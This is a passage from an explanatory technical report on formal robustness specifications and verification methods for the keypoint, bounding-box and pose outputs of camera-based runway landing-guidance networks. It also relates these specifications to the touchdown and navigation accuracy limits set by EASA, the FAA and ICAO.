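# Robustness specifications for keypoint, pose and bounding-box outputs of landing-guidance networks

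## How does a camera-based landing system work, and what is a robustness specification?

A camera-based landing system estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from the images of a forward-looking camera, and uses that estimate to guide the landing. It does roughly the same job as the instrument landing system (ILS), the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway in poor visibility, but it needs no ground equipment and doesn't rely on satellite signals, which can be jammed. Recent designs process the images with neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those constants how far the output will shift when the image gets slightly darker or noisier. A robustness specification sets a limit on that shift, stated precisely enough for a program to prove that it holds.

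### From image to steering

The usual design uses two networks. The first, the detector, takes the whole image and returns a bounding box, the tightest upright rectangle around the runway. Software crops the image to this box and passes the crop to the second network, which locates keypoints. These are image points with known physical counterparts, usually the four runway corners. A geometric routine uses the keypoints to compute the pose, six numbers that give the camera's position and orientation relative to the runway. Guidance software then compares the pose with the intended descent path and sends the difference to the pilot's display or the autopilot.

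Cropping helps because a distant runway fills very little of the frame. Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues, in *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, crop with a margin of 0.2 times the box size and report that this makes the corner search faster and more accurate. However, the search then depends on the box. If the box cuts off a corner, the second network never receives that corner's pixels.

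*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) uses the same architecture and credits it to Daedalean, a Swiss company that studied its own landing system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2020 and 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes that system in unusual detail. The FAA made the report public in May 2022 (AVweb, 2022). The camera delivered images of 3000 × 4096 pixels six times a second. A detector and a tracker found the runway and followed it from frame to frame. The software then enlarged the box around the runway to three times its size and rescaled the contents to 128 × 128 pixels for the second network.

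At that point the Daedalean design departs from the corner scheme. Its second network estimated six parameters of the runway's outline: the two coordinates of the vanishing point where the sidelines would meet, three angles, and the distance in pixels to the threshold, the near end of the runway. A closed formula then computed the pose from these six numbers and the runway's width, which came from a database. Balduzzi and colleagues had two reasons for not relying on the four corners alone. The first is that corners are not always visible, because trees or weather can hide them and the near ones leave the picture once the aircraft has passed the threshold. The second, which matters more for what follows, is that the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the sidelines, so a small error in one corner can become a large error in altitude.

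A Kalman filter smoothed the sequence of poses by weighing each new measurement against a prediction from the aircraft's motion. The system's final outputs were the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its horizontal and vertical deviation from the glide slope, each with an uncertainty. The system was designed to work from 2 nautical miles (NM) to 0.3 NM before the threshold, in daylight and good visibility.

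Daedalean flew the prototype in a Cessna 182 in Florida on 31 March 2021, making eighteen approaches over two flights, according to the report. On the first approach, the system engaged at about 1.9 NM and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the descent. The glide-slope angle is measured from a point 1,000 m beyond the threshold, so 0.3° is roughly 24 m of height at 1.9 NM and 8 m at 0.3 NM. The testers assumed a GPS uncertainty of 10 m, which made the GPS track too coarse a reference to confirm the system's accuracy at close range.

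The system also failed in several ways. It lost the runway for a few seconds during hard manoeuvres, because the onboard computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds. On two approaches to a runway absent from the training data, a parallel runway came into view first and the system gave no guidance. On two others it locked onto something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The check that should reject unfamiliar images was not yet running. While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges. A small error in the database's runway width shifted the estimated distance and altitude, but the angles stayed correct.

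All of this describes a prototype from five years ago, running on development hardware. FAA-sponsored work has since moved to harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument, at the strictest level of design assurance, for a hypothetical system that steers the aircraft along the centreline after touchdown.

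In the Daedalean study's hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance in a fully autonomous landing as catastrophic. But they list robustness to small perturbations, the subject of this report, among the properties that a full process would still have to study. They did blur patches of 8 × 8 pixels one at a time, and found that the pose estimate reacted most to changes on the runway, especially at its corners and edges, and at the horizon. This test is a useful diagnostic, but it covers only the changes they tried.

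Their sample requirements for the second network have the same gap. They limit the input to brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and distance between 0.3 and 2 NM. The output must be runway geometry "corresponding to a runway within the image", but they give no figure for how closely it must correspond.

### LARD, the public test material

Outside researchers need images that anyone can download, and much of the published work uses LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, released synthetic approach images made with Google Earth and a smaller set of hand-labelled frames from real landings. They also released the generator, which uses the known geometry to compute the position of the runway corners in each image. Ferreira and colleagues count 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways in the first version. Its test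 set adds 2,212 synthetic images and only 103 real ones.

The March 2026 version, by Bougacha and colleagues, is much larger. It contains around 110,000 images of 1024 × 1024 pixels from three satellite imagery providers and two flight simulators. The images cover 260 airports, many with several runways, whereas the first version handled only airports with one runway. The aircraft positions lie between 6,000 m and 280 m before the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline. The dataset still assumes optimal weather, so results on LARD don't show how a network performs in fog, in snow or at night.

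A specification measures error against the dataset's labels, so their accuracy matters. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners that is often wrong by several metres. The same coordinates also land in slightly different places in each image source. They therefore rendered every threshold from directly above, trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled examples to find the corners, and computed corrected coordinates for each source. The "true" corners in LARD 2.0 thus come partly from another neural network, which is probably good at this narrow task but not error-free.

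### Projection and PnP

The pinhole model describes how a point in the world lands on the image. Take a point at X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. Its pixel coordinates are

u = u₀ + f·X/Z,  v = v₀ + f·Y/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the image centre. Division by Z makes distant things small. Runway corners have coordinates in a frame fixed to the runway, so a rotation R and a translation t must first carry them into the camera's frame. Ferreira and colleagues use the standard matrix form; with the scale factor s written out, it is

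s·(u, v, 1)ᵀ = K [R | t] (x, y, z, 1)ᵀ.

The matrix K holds the focal lengths and the image centre, which calibration supplies once for each camera. R and t together are the pose.

Perspective-n-Point, or PnP, runs this equation backwards. Given image points pᵢ and the known runway points Pᵢ that belong to them, it looks for the R and t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − project(K, R, t, Pᵢ)‖²,

the summed squared distance between where the network put the corners and where a camera in that pose would have seen them. Each corner contributes two numbers, so four corners give eight equations for six unknowns. Ferreira and colleagues add the midpoints of the two runway ends, for six points in total. They interpolate these from the detected corners, however, so the extra points carry no fresh measurement and inherit whatever error the corners have.

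The system must get the runway's real width and length from a source other than the image, because a runway twice as large and twice as far away would look the same. This is why the wrong database entry in Florida made the distance and altitude wrong but did not affect the angles. No requirement on the network could have caught that error, because it was in the database.

A typical LARD 2.0 scenario file sets a field of view of 60°, so for an image 1,024 pixels wide, f is about 887 pixels. By the formula, a runway 46 m wide, like the one at Orlando Melbourne where the Florida flights began, is about 7 pixels across at 6,000 m and about 146 pixels across at 280 m. A 3 m sideways error in a label shifts it by less than half a pixel at 6,000 m and by more than nine pixels at 280 m.

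### What a robustness specification is

A robustness specification is a statement of the form

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Here f is the network, X is the input set (the images the statement covers) and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Usually X consists of one real image x₀ and all its permitted perturbations. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) use three such sets for runway images. In the noise set, each pixel value may change independently by up to ε. In the brightness set, all pixel values shift by the same amount, and in the contrast set they are all scaled by the same factor. They assume that none of these changes moves the true runway box. This assumption is sound for noise, brightness and contrast, but it would fail for a perturbation that tilts the camera, because the correct box would change with the image.

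Researchers first developed this kind of statement mainly for classifiers, networks that sort images into categories. Suppose a classifier computes one score each for "runway", "road" and "river" and the highest score decides the label. If k is the true class, the specification reads

for all x in X and every class j ≠ k, fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x).

The acceptable set Y contains every list of scores in which the true class has the highest score. Noise may change the scores a lot, but the requirement is met as long as the true class still scores highest, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. This requirement is sensible for the river with two bridges, where the error was a wrong category.

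Suppose the second network puts a runway corner at pixel (412, 305), and a little noise moves it to (414, 305). This network has no competing scores to compare, and comparing the two coordinates with each other is meaningless. Read literally, "the label must not change" requires an identical output. Y is then a single point, so almost any perturbation violates the specification, and a corner two pixels away fails just as one on the opposite side of the image does. Treating each pixel as its own class, as one might for a network that outputs a heatmap (a score for every pixel), has the same problem. Requiring only that the network still report a runway is too weak, because it accepts any corner position and so rules out no error that matters for guidance.

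Whether a two-pixel error is acceptable depends on how far the aircraft is from the runway. With the LARD camera above, two pixels correspond to about 13.5 m across the runway at a distance of 6,000 m and about 0.6 m at 280 m. A useful Y for a corner therefore needs a numerical error limit, which has to come from what the landing can tolerate because the network doesn't supply one.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

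Testing cannot prove a statement about all x in X because there are far too many images to try. A colour crop of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and the number of possible images is enormous even if each value may vary only within a small interval. A verifier instead computes output bounds, which are limits that contain every output the network can give for inputs in X.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with its lowest and highest permitted values and passes these pairs through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight; the upper bound does the reverse. Most networks follow each sum with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of the interval.

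A toy network shows both the method and its weakness. Let a be a single pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the network compute

h₁ = ReLU(2a),  h₂ = ReLU(a + 0.5),  u = 100 + 10h₁ − 10h₂,

with u as the horizontal position of a corner. Interval propagation gives h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest u then combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which makes 97, and the highest u is 103. But h₁ and h₂ depend on the same pixel and rise together, so those combinations never occur. The network's real output is 95 + 10a, which lies between 99 and 101. The interval bounds are three times too wide.

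Linear bounds track such dependencies. Instead of two numbers, the verifier stores two linear functions of the inputs for each unit, one below its value and one above. In the toy network, this recovers 95 + 10a exactly. The bounds become looser when the input z of a ReLU can be either negative or positive, ranging from L < 0 to U > 0. No single linear function matches the ReLU over this range, so the verifier encloses it between a line below and the line U(z − L)/(U − L) above. Each such unit adds some looseness, and deep networks can have many of them.

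Cohen and colleagues use interval propagation, a linear method called CROWN and a hybrid of the two. For a detector, these methods give lower and upper limits on each of the four box coordinates, which the team then uses to bound the overlap with the true box (IoU, the shared area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together). They warn that the network must not be too large. Theirs has three convolutional and three fully connected layers and takes images of 256 × 256 pixels, much smaller than the 12-megapixel images that Daedalean's detector received.

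A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Bound propagation is sound because its bounds contain every output the network can produce on X, so if the bounds fit inside Y, the outputs do too. A method is complete if it also proves every true property, given enough time. Bound propagation is incomplete. In the toy network, the specification holds with a tolerance of two pixels around 100, but the proof fails because the interval bounds of 97 and 103 lie outside the allowed range of 98 to 102. Complete methods split X or the undecided ReLUs into cases and bound each case separately until every one is settled. The number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU, which in practice limits these methods to small networks or small input sets.

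So a "not proved" result from a verifier does not show that the network fails. The central theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the detector is stable on X if the worst box within the bounds overlaps the true box well enough. If the overlap is too small, the detector may still be stable. Showing a failure requires a counterexample, a specific image in X whose output lies outside Y. In the toy network, a half-pixel tolerance has a counterexample, because a = 0.6 puts the corner at 101. No counterexample exists under the two-pixel tolerance, and the interval method failed to prove robustness there only because it was too imprecise.

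The difference matters for reading the verified rate, the share of tested images for which a verifier proved the specification. Suppose the verifier proves it for 30 of 40 images and a separate search finds counterexamples for 4 others. The network is then robust on at least 75% and at most 90% of the images. A tighter verifier or a better search could settle the remaining 6.

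## What can a specification say when the output is a coordinate instead of a class?

A verified rate is informative only if the reader knows what the verifier proved. The true label fixes the acceptable set Y for a classifier, but for a runway corner somebody has to choose the point from which to measure the error, the shape of Y, whether the tolerance changes with distance, how many images must comply and whether the network may give no answer. Somebody also has to choose the input set X. Existing papers make different choices, so equal verified rates can represent quite different guarantees.

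### Error from the truth or from the clean prediction

Write v* for a corner's true position in the image and f(x) for the network's prediction. An accuracy specification limits the distance from the truth:

for all x in X, |f(x) − v*| ≤ τ.

A stability specification limits the distance from the prediction on the unperturbed image x₀:

for all x in X, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.

For a classifier, requiring the prediction on a perturbed image to match the clean prediction is the same as requiring it to match the ground truth, whenever the clean image gets the right label. The two requirements differ for coordinates because even a good prediction is usually a little off.

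Suppose guidance tolerates an error of 4 pixels, and on the clean image the network puts the corner 3 pixels to the right of its true position. Noise then pushes the prediction another 2 pixels to the right. The network passes a 2-pixel stability test, but the corner is now 5 pixels off, which is too much. In general the final error can reach the clean error plus δ, so stability guarantees accuracy only if

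δ ≤ τ − |f(x₀) − v*|,

which is 1 pixel here. This is stricter than necessary, since the prediction could move 7 pixels to the left and still lie within 4 pixels of the truth. Where a good label exists, it makes more sense to check accuracy directly. The verifier computes the same output bounds in both cases and only compares them with a different interval.

Stability alone also proves very little about quality, since a network that puts the corner at (412, 305) in every image is perfectly stable but useless. However, checking stability requires no labels, so it can be done on flight footage that nobody has annotated. It also helps where labels are poor. At 280 m, for example, a 3 m labelling error exceeds a 4-pixel tolerance.

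The names used in the literature can be misleading. Cohen and colleagues call their property "stability", but it requires overlap with the true box, so it is an accuracy specification in the sense used here. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses photographs of a parked aircraft and compares the estimated pose with the pose PnP computes from the true keypoints. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses the same photographs and measures keypoint errors relative to the true keypoints.

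A network can violate an accuracy specification even on an unperturbed image, and Luo and Liu exclude such images from their verified rate. Of their 200 photographs, only 97 have acceptable clean predictions at the tightest tolerance. In one test at that tolerance, they prove robustness for 10 images and report a rate of 10.3% of the 97, which is 5% of all 200. The lower figure is closer to what an operator needs to know, because a system in service also has to handle images like the other 103.

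### One limit per coordinate, a joint limit or a score

The simplest acceptable set gives each coordinate of each corner i its own interval:

|uᵢ − uᵢ*| ≤ τᵢ and |vᵢ − vᵢ*| ≤ τᵢ′.

This suits bound propagation, which produces limits for each coordinate anyway. Its drawback is that it ignores how errors combine. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the system uses the midpoint of the two near corners to find its sideways position and their separation to find its distance. Let e_L and e_R be the horizontal errors of the left and right corner in pixels, and let the landing tolerate

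|e_L + e_R|/2 ≤ 4 and |e_R − e_L| ≤ 2.

If both corners move 3 pixels to the right, the midpoint is off by 3 pixels but the separation is still correct, so the error is acceptable. Independent intervals for the two corners can't account for this shared movement, because they also allow the left corner to move left while the right corner moves right. An equal split therefore leaves each corner a tolerance of only 1 pixel, and the resulting square covers one eighth of the acceptable area.

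A joint specification keeps the whole area. It stacks all coordinate errors into one vector δv and requires

P·δv ≤ b,

where each row of the matrix P and the matching entry of b give one linear inequality. Such a set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The example above needs four rows. Luo and Liu use this form for 23 keypoints on the aircraft, with a polytope that they derive from limits on the pose error.

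In the 2024 work, Luo and colleagues had the same kind of polytope but no verifier that could handle the dependence between keypoints. They therefore looked for a large box of independent intervals inside it. A box with half-widths τⱼ fits if, for every row i,

Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ|·τⱼ ≤ bᵢ.

The absolute values make all errors add up in the worst direction, as in the two-corner example, so having many keypoints can leave very little tolerance for each one. Luo and Liu compared the two approaches at half the original pose tolerance, with one small object pasted in beside the aircraft. The joint method proved 196 of 198 images robust, and the independent method proved none. The geometry predicts a gain for the joint method, but the shape of Y is probably not the only reason for the gap, since the older, independent method also merges pixels into patches and treats every patch as a class.

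A third option is to put a limit on a score that combines the coordinates nonlinearly. For bounding boxes the usual choice is

IoU(f(x), B*) ≥ t,

with B* the true box. Cohen and colleagues set t to 0.5 in their experiments. If the predicted box has the right size but sits s pixels too far to one side, and the box is w pixels wide, then the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). A threshold of 0.5 thus allows a sideways shift of w/3, provided that nothing else is wrong. An error in height uses up part of the same allowance.

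*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines a robust detection by two conditions, IoU ≥ t and IoA = 1. The second means that the predicted box covers the whole true box, so the crop doesn't lose a corner. Although IoA is a ratio of areas, requiring it to equal 1 is a linear condition that each edge of the predicted box lies on or outside the matching edge of the true box.

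For pose, Luo and colleagues set a separate limit on each of the three angles and three distances:

|r̂ − r| ≤ ε_r and |t̂ − t| ≤ ε_t.

Their base values are 10° for every angle and 4, 4 and 20 m for the distances, which were chosen for the parked aircraft and are far too loose for a landing. These are intervals on the pose, but the network outputs keypoints and PnP computes the pose from them, so the intervals become nonlinear conditions on the keypoints.

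### A tolerance that is fixed or depends on distance

Near the image centre, a pixel covers the same angle at every distance, so a fixed tolerance of 4 pixels corresponds to about 0.26° for the LARD camera. This suits a requirement whose allowed error in metres shrinks in proportion to distance as the aircraft approaches.

If the requirement instead allows a sideways error of E(Z) metres at distance Z, the corner tolerance in pixels has to be

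τ(Z) = 887·E(Z)/Z.

A constant allowance of 2 m is then equivalent to 0.3 pixels at 6,000 m and 6.3 pixels at 280 m. A 0.3-pixel limit would be very hard to meet, so a sensible allowance in metres has to be larger at long range.

An IoU threshold behaves more like a constant number of metres, because the shift it permits scales with the size of the box. Seen from the centreline, the box around a 46 m wide runway is as wide as the runway's near end. An IoU of 0.5 therefore permits a sideways shift of about 15 m at any distance, which is most of the way from the centreline to the runway's edge. That is too loose for guidance. It may be too loose even for cropping, since a shift of one third of the box's width exceeds the margin of 0.2 that Ferreira and colleagues add before cropping.

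Setting a tolerance that varies with distance requires knowing the distance for every test image, which LARD's generator supplies. If X covers a range of distances, the writer can either let the tolerance vary within X or apply the smallest tolerance for that range throughout. Luo and colleagues recompute the polytope for each photograph because the effect of a keypoint error on the pose depends on the view, so their tolerance varies automatically.

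### Every image or a stated share of them

"For all x in X" allows no exceptions. The statistical alternative is

Pr(f(x) is in Y) ≥ 1 − α,

where x is a random image from some distribution and α is the permitted failure rate. Conformal prediction provides guarantees of this kind, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to runway boxes. The statistical form can cover weather and airports that no formula for X describes, but only if the images in service resemble those used for calibration. It also permits all the failures to fall together, for example on approaches into low sun.

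A verified rate is the share of test images for which the network is proved to meet the specification on every image in the surrounding input set. If the rate is 90%, the network may be right on more than 90% of perturbed images, because it may also be right on most images in the unproved sets.

Random sampling gives a weaker result than a proof, even when every sample passes. Luo and Liu draw 100 images from each input set and count the set as empirically robust if all 100 meet the tolerance. Even then, at 95% confidence, almost 3% of the images this sampling would produce could still fail. A verifier must rule out those failures too. The share of sets that pass sampling is useful mainly as an upper bound on the share that can be verified.

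### When the network gives no answer

A landing system can withhold its output when it doesn't find the runway, as Daedalean's did on two of the Florida approaches. A pilot or autopilot that notices missing guidance can break off the approach, so there is a good case for accepting it:

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y or f(x) = none.

On its own, however, this specification would pass a detector that never reports a runway. It needs a companion,

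for all x in X′, f(x) ≠ none,

where X′ contains the images on which the system has to work, such as clear daylight views within its operating range. X′ can be smaller than X. In fog, for instance, the writer might accept a missing answer but still forbid a wrong one.

The verification papers mostly don't address this question, because their networks always produce an output. The runway detector of Cohen and colleagues outputs only the four box coordinates, with no confidence value. Their general definition uses the candidate box with the highest confidence, however low that is. If the output bounds are so wide that the box's left and right edges could cross, they set the worst-case IoU to 0, so the proof fails. In the keypoint detector of Luo and Liu, each keypoint is the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap, which exists even when the heatmap is almost flat. A real system would probably add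 a confidence threshold. The verifier would then have to show that every image in X either falls below the threshold or gives an acceptable position.

### Perturbations that leave the runway in place

In symbols, the noise set is

X = {x : |xₚ − x₀ₚ| ≤ ε for every pixel value p}.

The 256 × 256 colour images of Cohen and colleagues each have 196,608 values that vary independently. They test values of ε up to 0.002, which is about half a grey level in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues object that realistic disturbances are not independent noise, because changes in light, weather or motion blur affect neighbouring pixels together. A noise set large enough to contain a passing cloud's shadow would also contain vast numbers of images that no camera would record, and the verifier would have to prove the specification for all of them.

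Brightness and contrast sets have a single free quantity each:

x = x₀ + β with |β| ≤ β_max,  or  x = (1 + c)·x₀ with |c| ≤ c_max.

Brightness changes are much easier to verify than noise, so the permitted change can be larger. Cohen and colleagues allow a brightness shift of up to 0.02, ten times their noise limit. Luo and Liu test brightness shifts of only 1 and 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and contrast changes of at most 1%. The light during an approach can easily change by more than that.

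A convex hull of images covers more varied disturbances. The writer supplies the original image x₀ and n altered versions x₁ to xₙ, and X contains all their blends:

X = {Σᵢ ωᵢxᵢ : ωᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ ωᵢ = 1}.

The altered images can come from a simulator, an image generator or simple editing. Luo and colleagues pasted airport vehicles, people and other objects into their photographs. The blends between "no truck" and "truck" show a truck at every degree of transparency. Brightness requires only two altered images, one at each end of the range. The hull contains every shift in between exactly, except where a pixel reaches pure black or white and can't change further.

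Even with the same network and tolerance, how often a specification can be proved depends heavily on which disturbances the hull contains. In Luo and Liu's tests at the loosest tolerance, the joint method proved 99.5% of the eligible images with one object beside the aircraft and 97.0% with four. When the objects overlapped the aircraft, the rate fell from 95.4% with one object to 51.6% with four. For landing, a specification that covers disturbances only in the grass beside the runway would likewise be much easier to prove than one that includes a vehicle on the threshold.

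Luo and colleagues point out that convex hulls do not capture camera movement. For example, the average of two images of a runway taken from slightly different angles shows two faint runways. A camera halfway between would record one solid runway in an intermediate position, and that image is not in the hull.

### Camera motion moves the true corners

When the camera turns or shifts, the runway moves in the image and so do its true corners. A yaw of 1° to the right moves a corner at the centre of a LARD image by 887·tan 1°, or about 15 pixels, to the left. If the acceptable set stays around the old position with a tolerance of 4 pixels, a perfect network fails the test once the yaw exceeds 0.26°, and a network that ignores the movement passes. The acceptable set has to move too:

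for all κ in 𝓑, |f(x_κ) − v*(κ)| ≤ τ.

Here κ is the change in the camera's pose, 𝓑 is its permitted range, x_κ is the image after the change, and v*(κ) is the corner's new true position. A stability specification needs the same correction, because the prediction should move by the right amount when the camera moves.

The same issue arises in a two-network system even when the camera does not move. The second network outputs corner positions relative to the edge of the crop, so shifting the detector's box changes the correct answer.

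Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify networks against camera motion. The team comes from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. Their method relies on the fact that a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix acting on image coordinates, connects any two pinhole views of a flat surface. For a camera with calibration matrix K that rotates by R and translates by t, it is

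H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹,

where n is the direction perpendicular to the surface and d the surface's offset from the first camera. For each pixel of the new image, the inverse of H gives the matching point in the original. Interpolation between the four pixels around that point gives the new value, which the team writes as G(κ).

As κ varies, G(κ) traces an irregular curve, for example from dark grass to a white runway marking and back. Verifiers need linear bounds, so the method divides the range of κ into pieces, samples the curve in each and fits a straight line below the samples. Between two samples, however, the curve may dip below the line. Lipschitz optimization finds out how far. Let J(κ) be the height of the line above the curve, and let L be a limit on how fast J can change. Between neighbouring samples κ₁ and κ₂, J cannot exceed

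(J(κ₁) + J(κ₂))/2 + L·|κ₂ − κ₁|/2.

Suppose J is 0.01 at one sample and 0.03 at the next, 1° away, and L is 0.1 per degree. The limit on J between them is the average of the two values plus half of L times the interval, or 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. Halving the interval halves the second term. The program keeps splitting intervals until no limit exceeds the largest J it has found by more than a chosen margin. It then lowers the line by that largest J plus the margin, which makes the line a sound lower bound. The same procedure gives an upper bound. For small image rotations, Durand and colleagues report up to 89% less computing time than an earlier method that handled only two-dimensional transformations.

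The verifier VENUS takes the bounds for all pixels, encodes the network as linear constraints with binary variables for the ReLUs, and checks whether any permitted κ can change the network's output. In the runway case study, a network trained on LARD determines whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue or go around. VENUS certified only 16% of the test images under translations of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°.

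These shares are lower bounds, because the pixel bounds given to VENUS also include images that no camera motion produces. The result is still discouraging, because a 10 cm sideways move shifts a runway threshold 280 m away by only about a third of a pixel in a 1,024-pixel LARD image. Durand and colleagues trained the network without a robustness objective and suggest robust training as the next step.

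The method assumes that the scene is nearly flat, which holds for the runway but not for trees, hangars or hills around it. For pure rotations the formula is exact in any scene, so the 1% figure doesn't depend on flatness. The program also has to fill in any parts of the new view that lie outside the original image, and how it does so affects the result. On a benchmark of small object photographs, the certified share under yaws of up to 2.5° was 34% with black filling and 42% with repeated edge pixels.

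### What a corner or pose version would need

The runway network in this case study is a classifier. "Runway visible" remains the right answer after a small camera movement, so the set of acceptable outputs could stay fixed. If the network predicted corners instead, the set would have to move with the true corner positions v*(κ). These are easy to compute because the homography that moves the runway's pixels also moves its corners.

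Comparing the output with the true corner position is difficult because both change with yaw. As yaw varies from 0° to 0.5°, for example, a central corner moves 7.7 pixels. Even if the network locates the corner perfectly, a verifier that only bounds the output to this 7.7-pixel interval loses the link between output and yaw. It must then allow for the output being at one end of the interval while the true corner is at the other, so it can't prove any tolerance below 7.7 pixels.

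Splitting the yaw range into eight parts brings this slack below 1 pixel, but splitting all six pose variables this way makes 262,144 cases per image. It is better to keep κ as a variable up to the output and bound the difference f(x_κ) − v*(κ) directly. The pixel bounds of Durand and colleagues are already linear in κ, so their approach should in principle extend to this. It would still need linear bounds on v*(κ) and a verifier that can handle a corner network, which is likely to be larger than a visibility classifier.

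Scenes that aren't flat need another way to bound the images. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs learned from photographs. It computes the darkest and brightest possible values of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and rotations, in scenes of up to 750,000 blobs. A follow-up with the same main title (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) passes these bounds on to neural networks, and the conference slides by Ji and colleagues list pose estimation as an intended use. A corner specification would again need bounds that stay linked to the camera's pose, because the darkest and brightest images alone don't show which pose produced which image.

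For a network or pipeline that outputs the pose, the moving truth is simply the camera's new pose p(κ), and the specification becomes

for all κ in 𝓑, |p̂(x_κ) − p(κ)| ≤ ε,

with a separate limit for each of the six numbers. If PnP computes the pose, the proof has to cover PnP as well as the network. Two recent methods start from the geometry of the image instead. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) encloses all images that a known target can produce from an uncertain pose. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) bounds the pose error relative to a known flat target, provided that the noise in the target's black-and-white image stays within a set budget.

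## How much position error do landing rules allow?

A designer can set the pose tolerance ε by starting from the limits that aviation authorities already have for automatic landing with radio and satellite guidance. Some restrict where the aircraft touches down, and others restrict the error in the guidance signal. None is a pose tolerance for a camera, so the designer has to derive one, and the result depends heavily on how they add up the errors.

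### Where the aircraft may touch down

The European limits are in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the certification rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The aircraft should touch down between 60 m and 823 m beyond the threshold, with its outboard landing gear no more than 21 m from the centreline. The lateral limit assumes a runway 45 m wide. No landing system can meet such limits every time, so EASA also gives acceptable probabilities of breaking them:

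| Event | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Touchdown more than 914 m beyond the threshold | – | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outboard landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

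For the "average" column, wind, aircraft weight, guidance signal and all other conditions vary as they would in service. For the "limit" column, one condition stays at its worst value while the rest vary.

The American figures are almost the same. They appear in the FAA's advisory circular *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued on 20 May 2026, which takes over the airworthiness criteria of an older circular, AC 120-28D. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to show compliance, but is not law. The FAA also applies the 21 m limit to the ground roll, until the aircraft has slowed to a safe taxi speed.

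Both authorities expect the applicant to show compliance by simulation and to check the simulation against flight tests. EASA notes that a typical programme has 100 landings, far too few to demonstrate a probability of one in a million directly.

The lateral limit applies to the wheels, so an airliner whose outboard wheels are 5 m from its centreline must touch down with that centreline within about 16 m of the runway centreline. If the lateral error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, a 10⁻⁶ probability of exceeding that distance corresponds to 4.9 standard deviations. One standard deviation is then 3.3 m, and 95% of landings have to be within about 6.5 m of the runway centreline. This calculation assumes that the error remains normally distributed far into the tails, where there is hardly any data.

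The permitted zone extends 763 m along the runway, but on a 3° descent path, every metre of height error moves the point where the path meets the runway by 19 m. An ILS glide path crosses the threshold at a height of about 15 m and reaches the ground about 286 m further on. If the aircraft flew straight down to the ground, a path 12 m too low would bring it to the 60 m limit. This figure is only a rough guide because real landings end with a flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose to slow the descent, and many systems use a radio altimeter for this. It still shows why height usually needs a tighter tolerance than distance.

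### How wrong the guidance may be

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the standards for landing guidance in Annex 10 to its founding convention, and member states adopt them into national rules. Fiji's aviation authority, CAAF, adopted the latest changes through its *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026). A note in that document lists accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability among the terms used to state navigation requirements.

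Accuracy describes the error in normal operation, usually as a limit that 95% of errors stay within, with no limit on the other 5%. Integrity is how far users can trust the guidance when something has gone wrong. An integrity requirement needs three numbers: an alert limit (the largest error that may go without a warning), a time to alert (how quickly the warning must follow), and an integrity risk (the permitted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time). Continuity is the probability that guidance working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. Availability is the share of time in which the service can be used.

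The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (2020) reproduces Annex 10's accuracy and time-to-alert figures for satellite guidance. The table below adds Annex 10's corresponding alert limits. An APV is an approach with vertical guidance that does not meet the standard for a full precision approach. Category I is the least demanding precision approach, in which the pilot must see the runway or its lights by a height of about 60 m or go around.

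| Operation | Accuracy (95%), horizontal / vertical | Alert limit, horizontal / vertical | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
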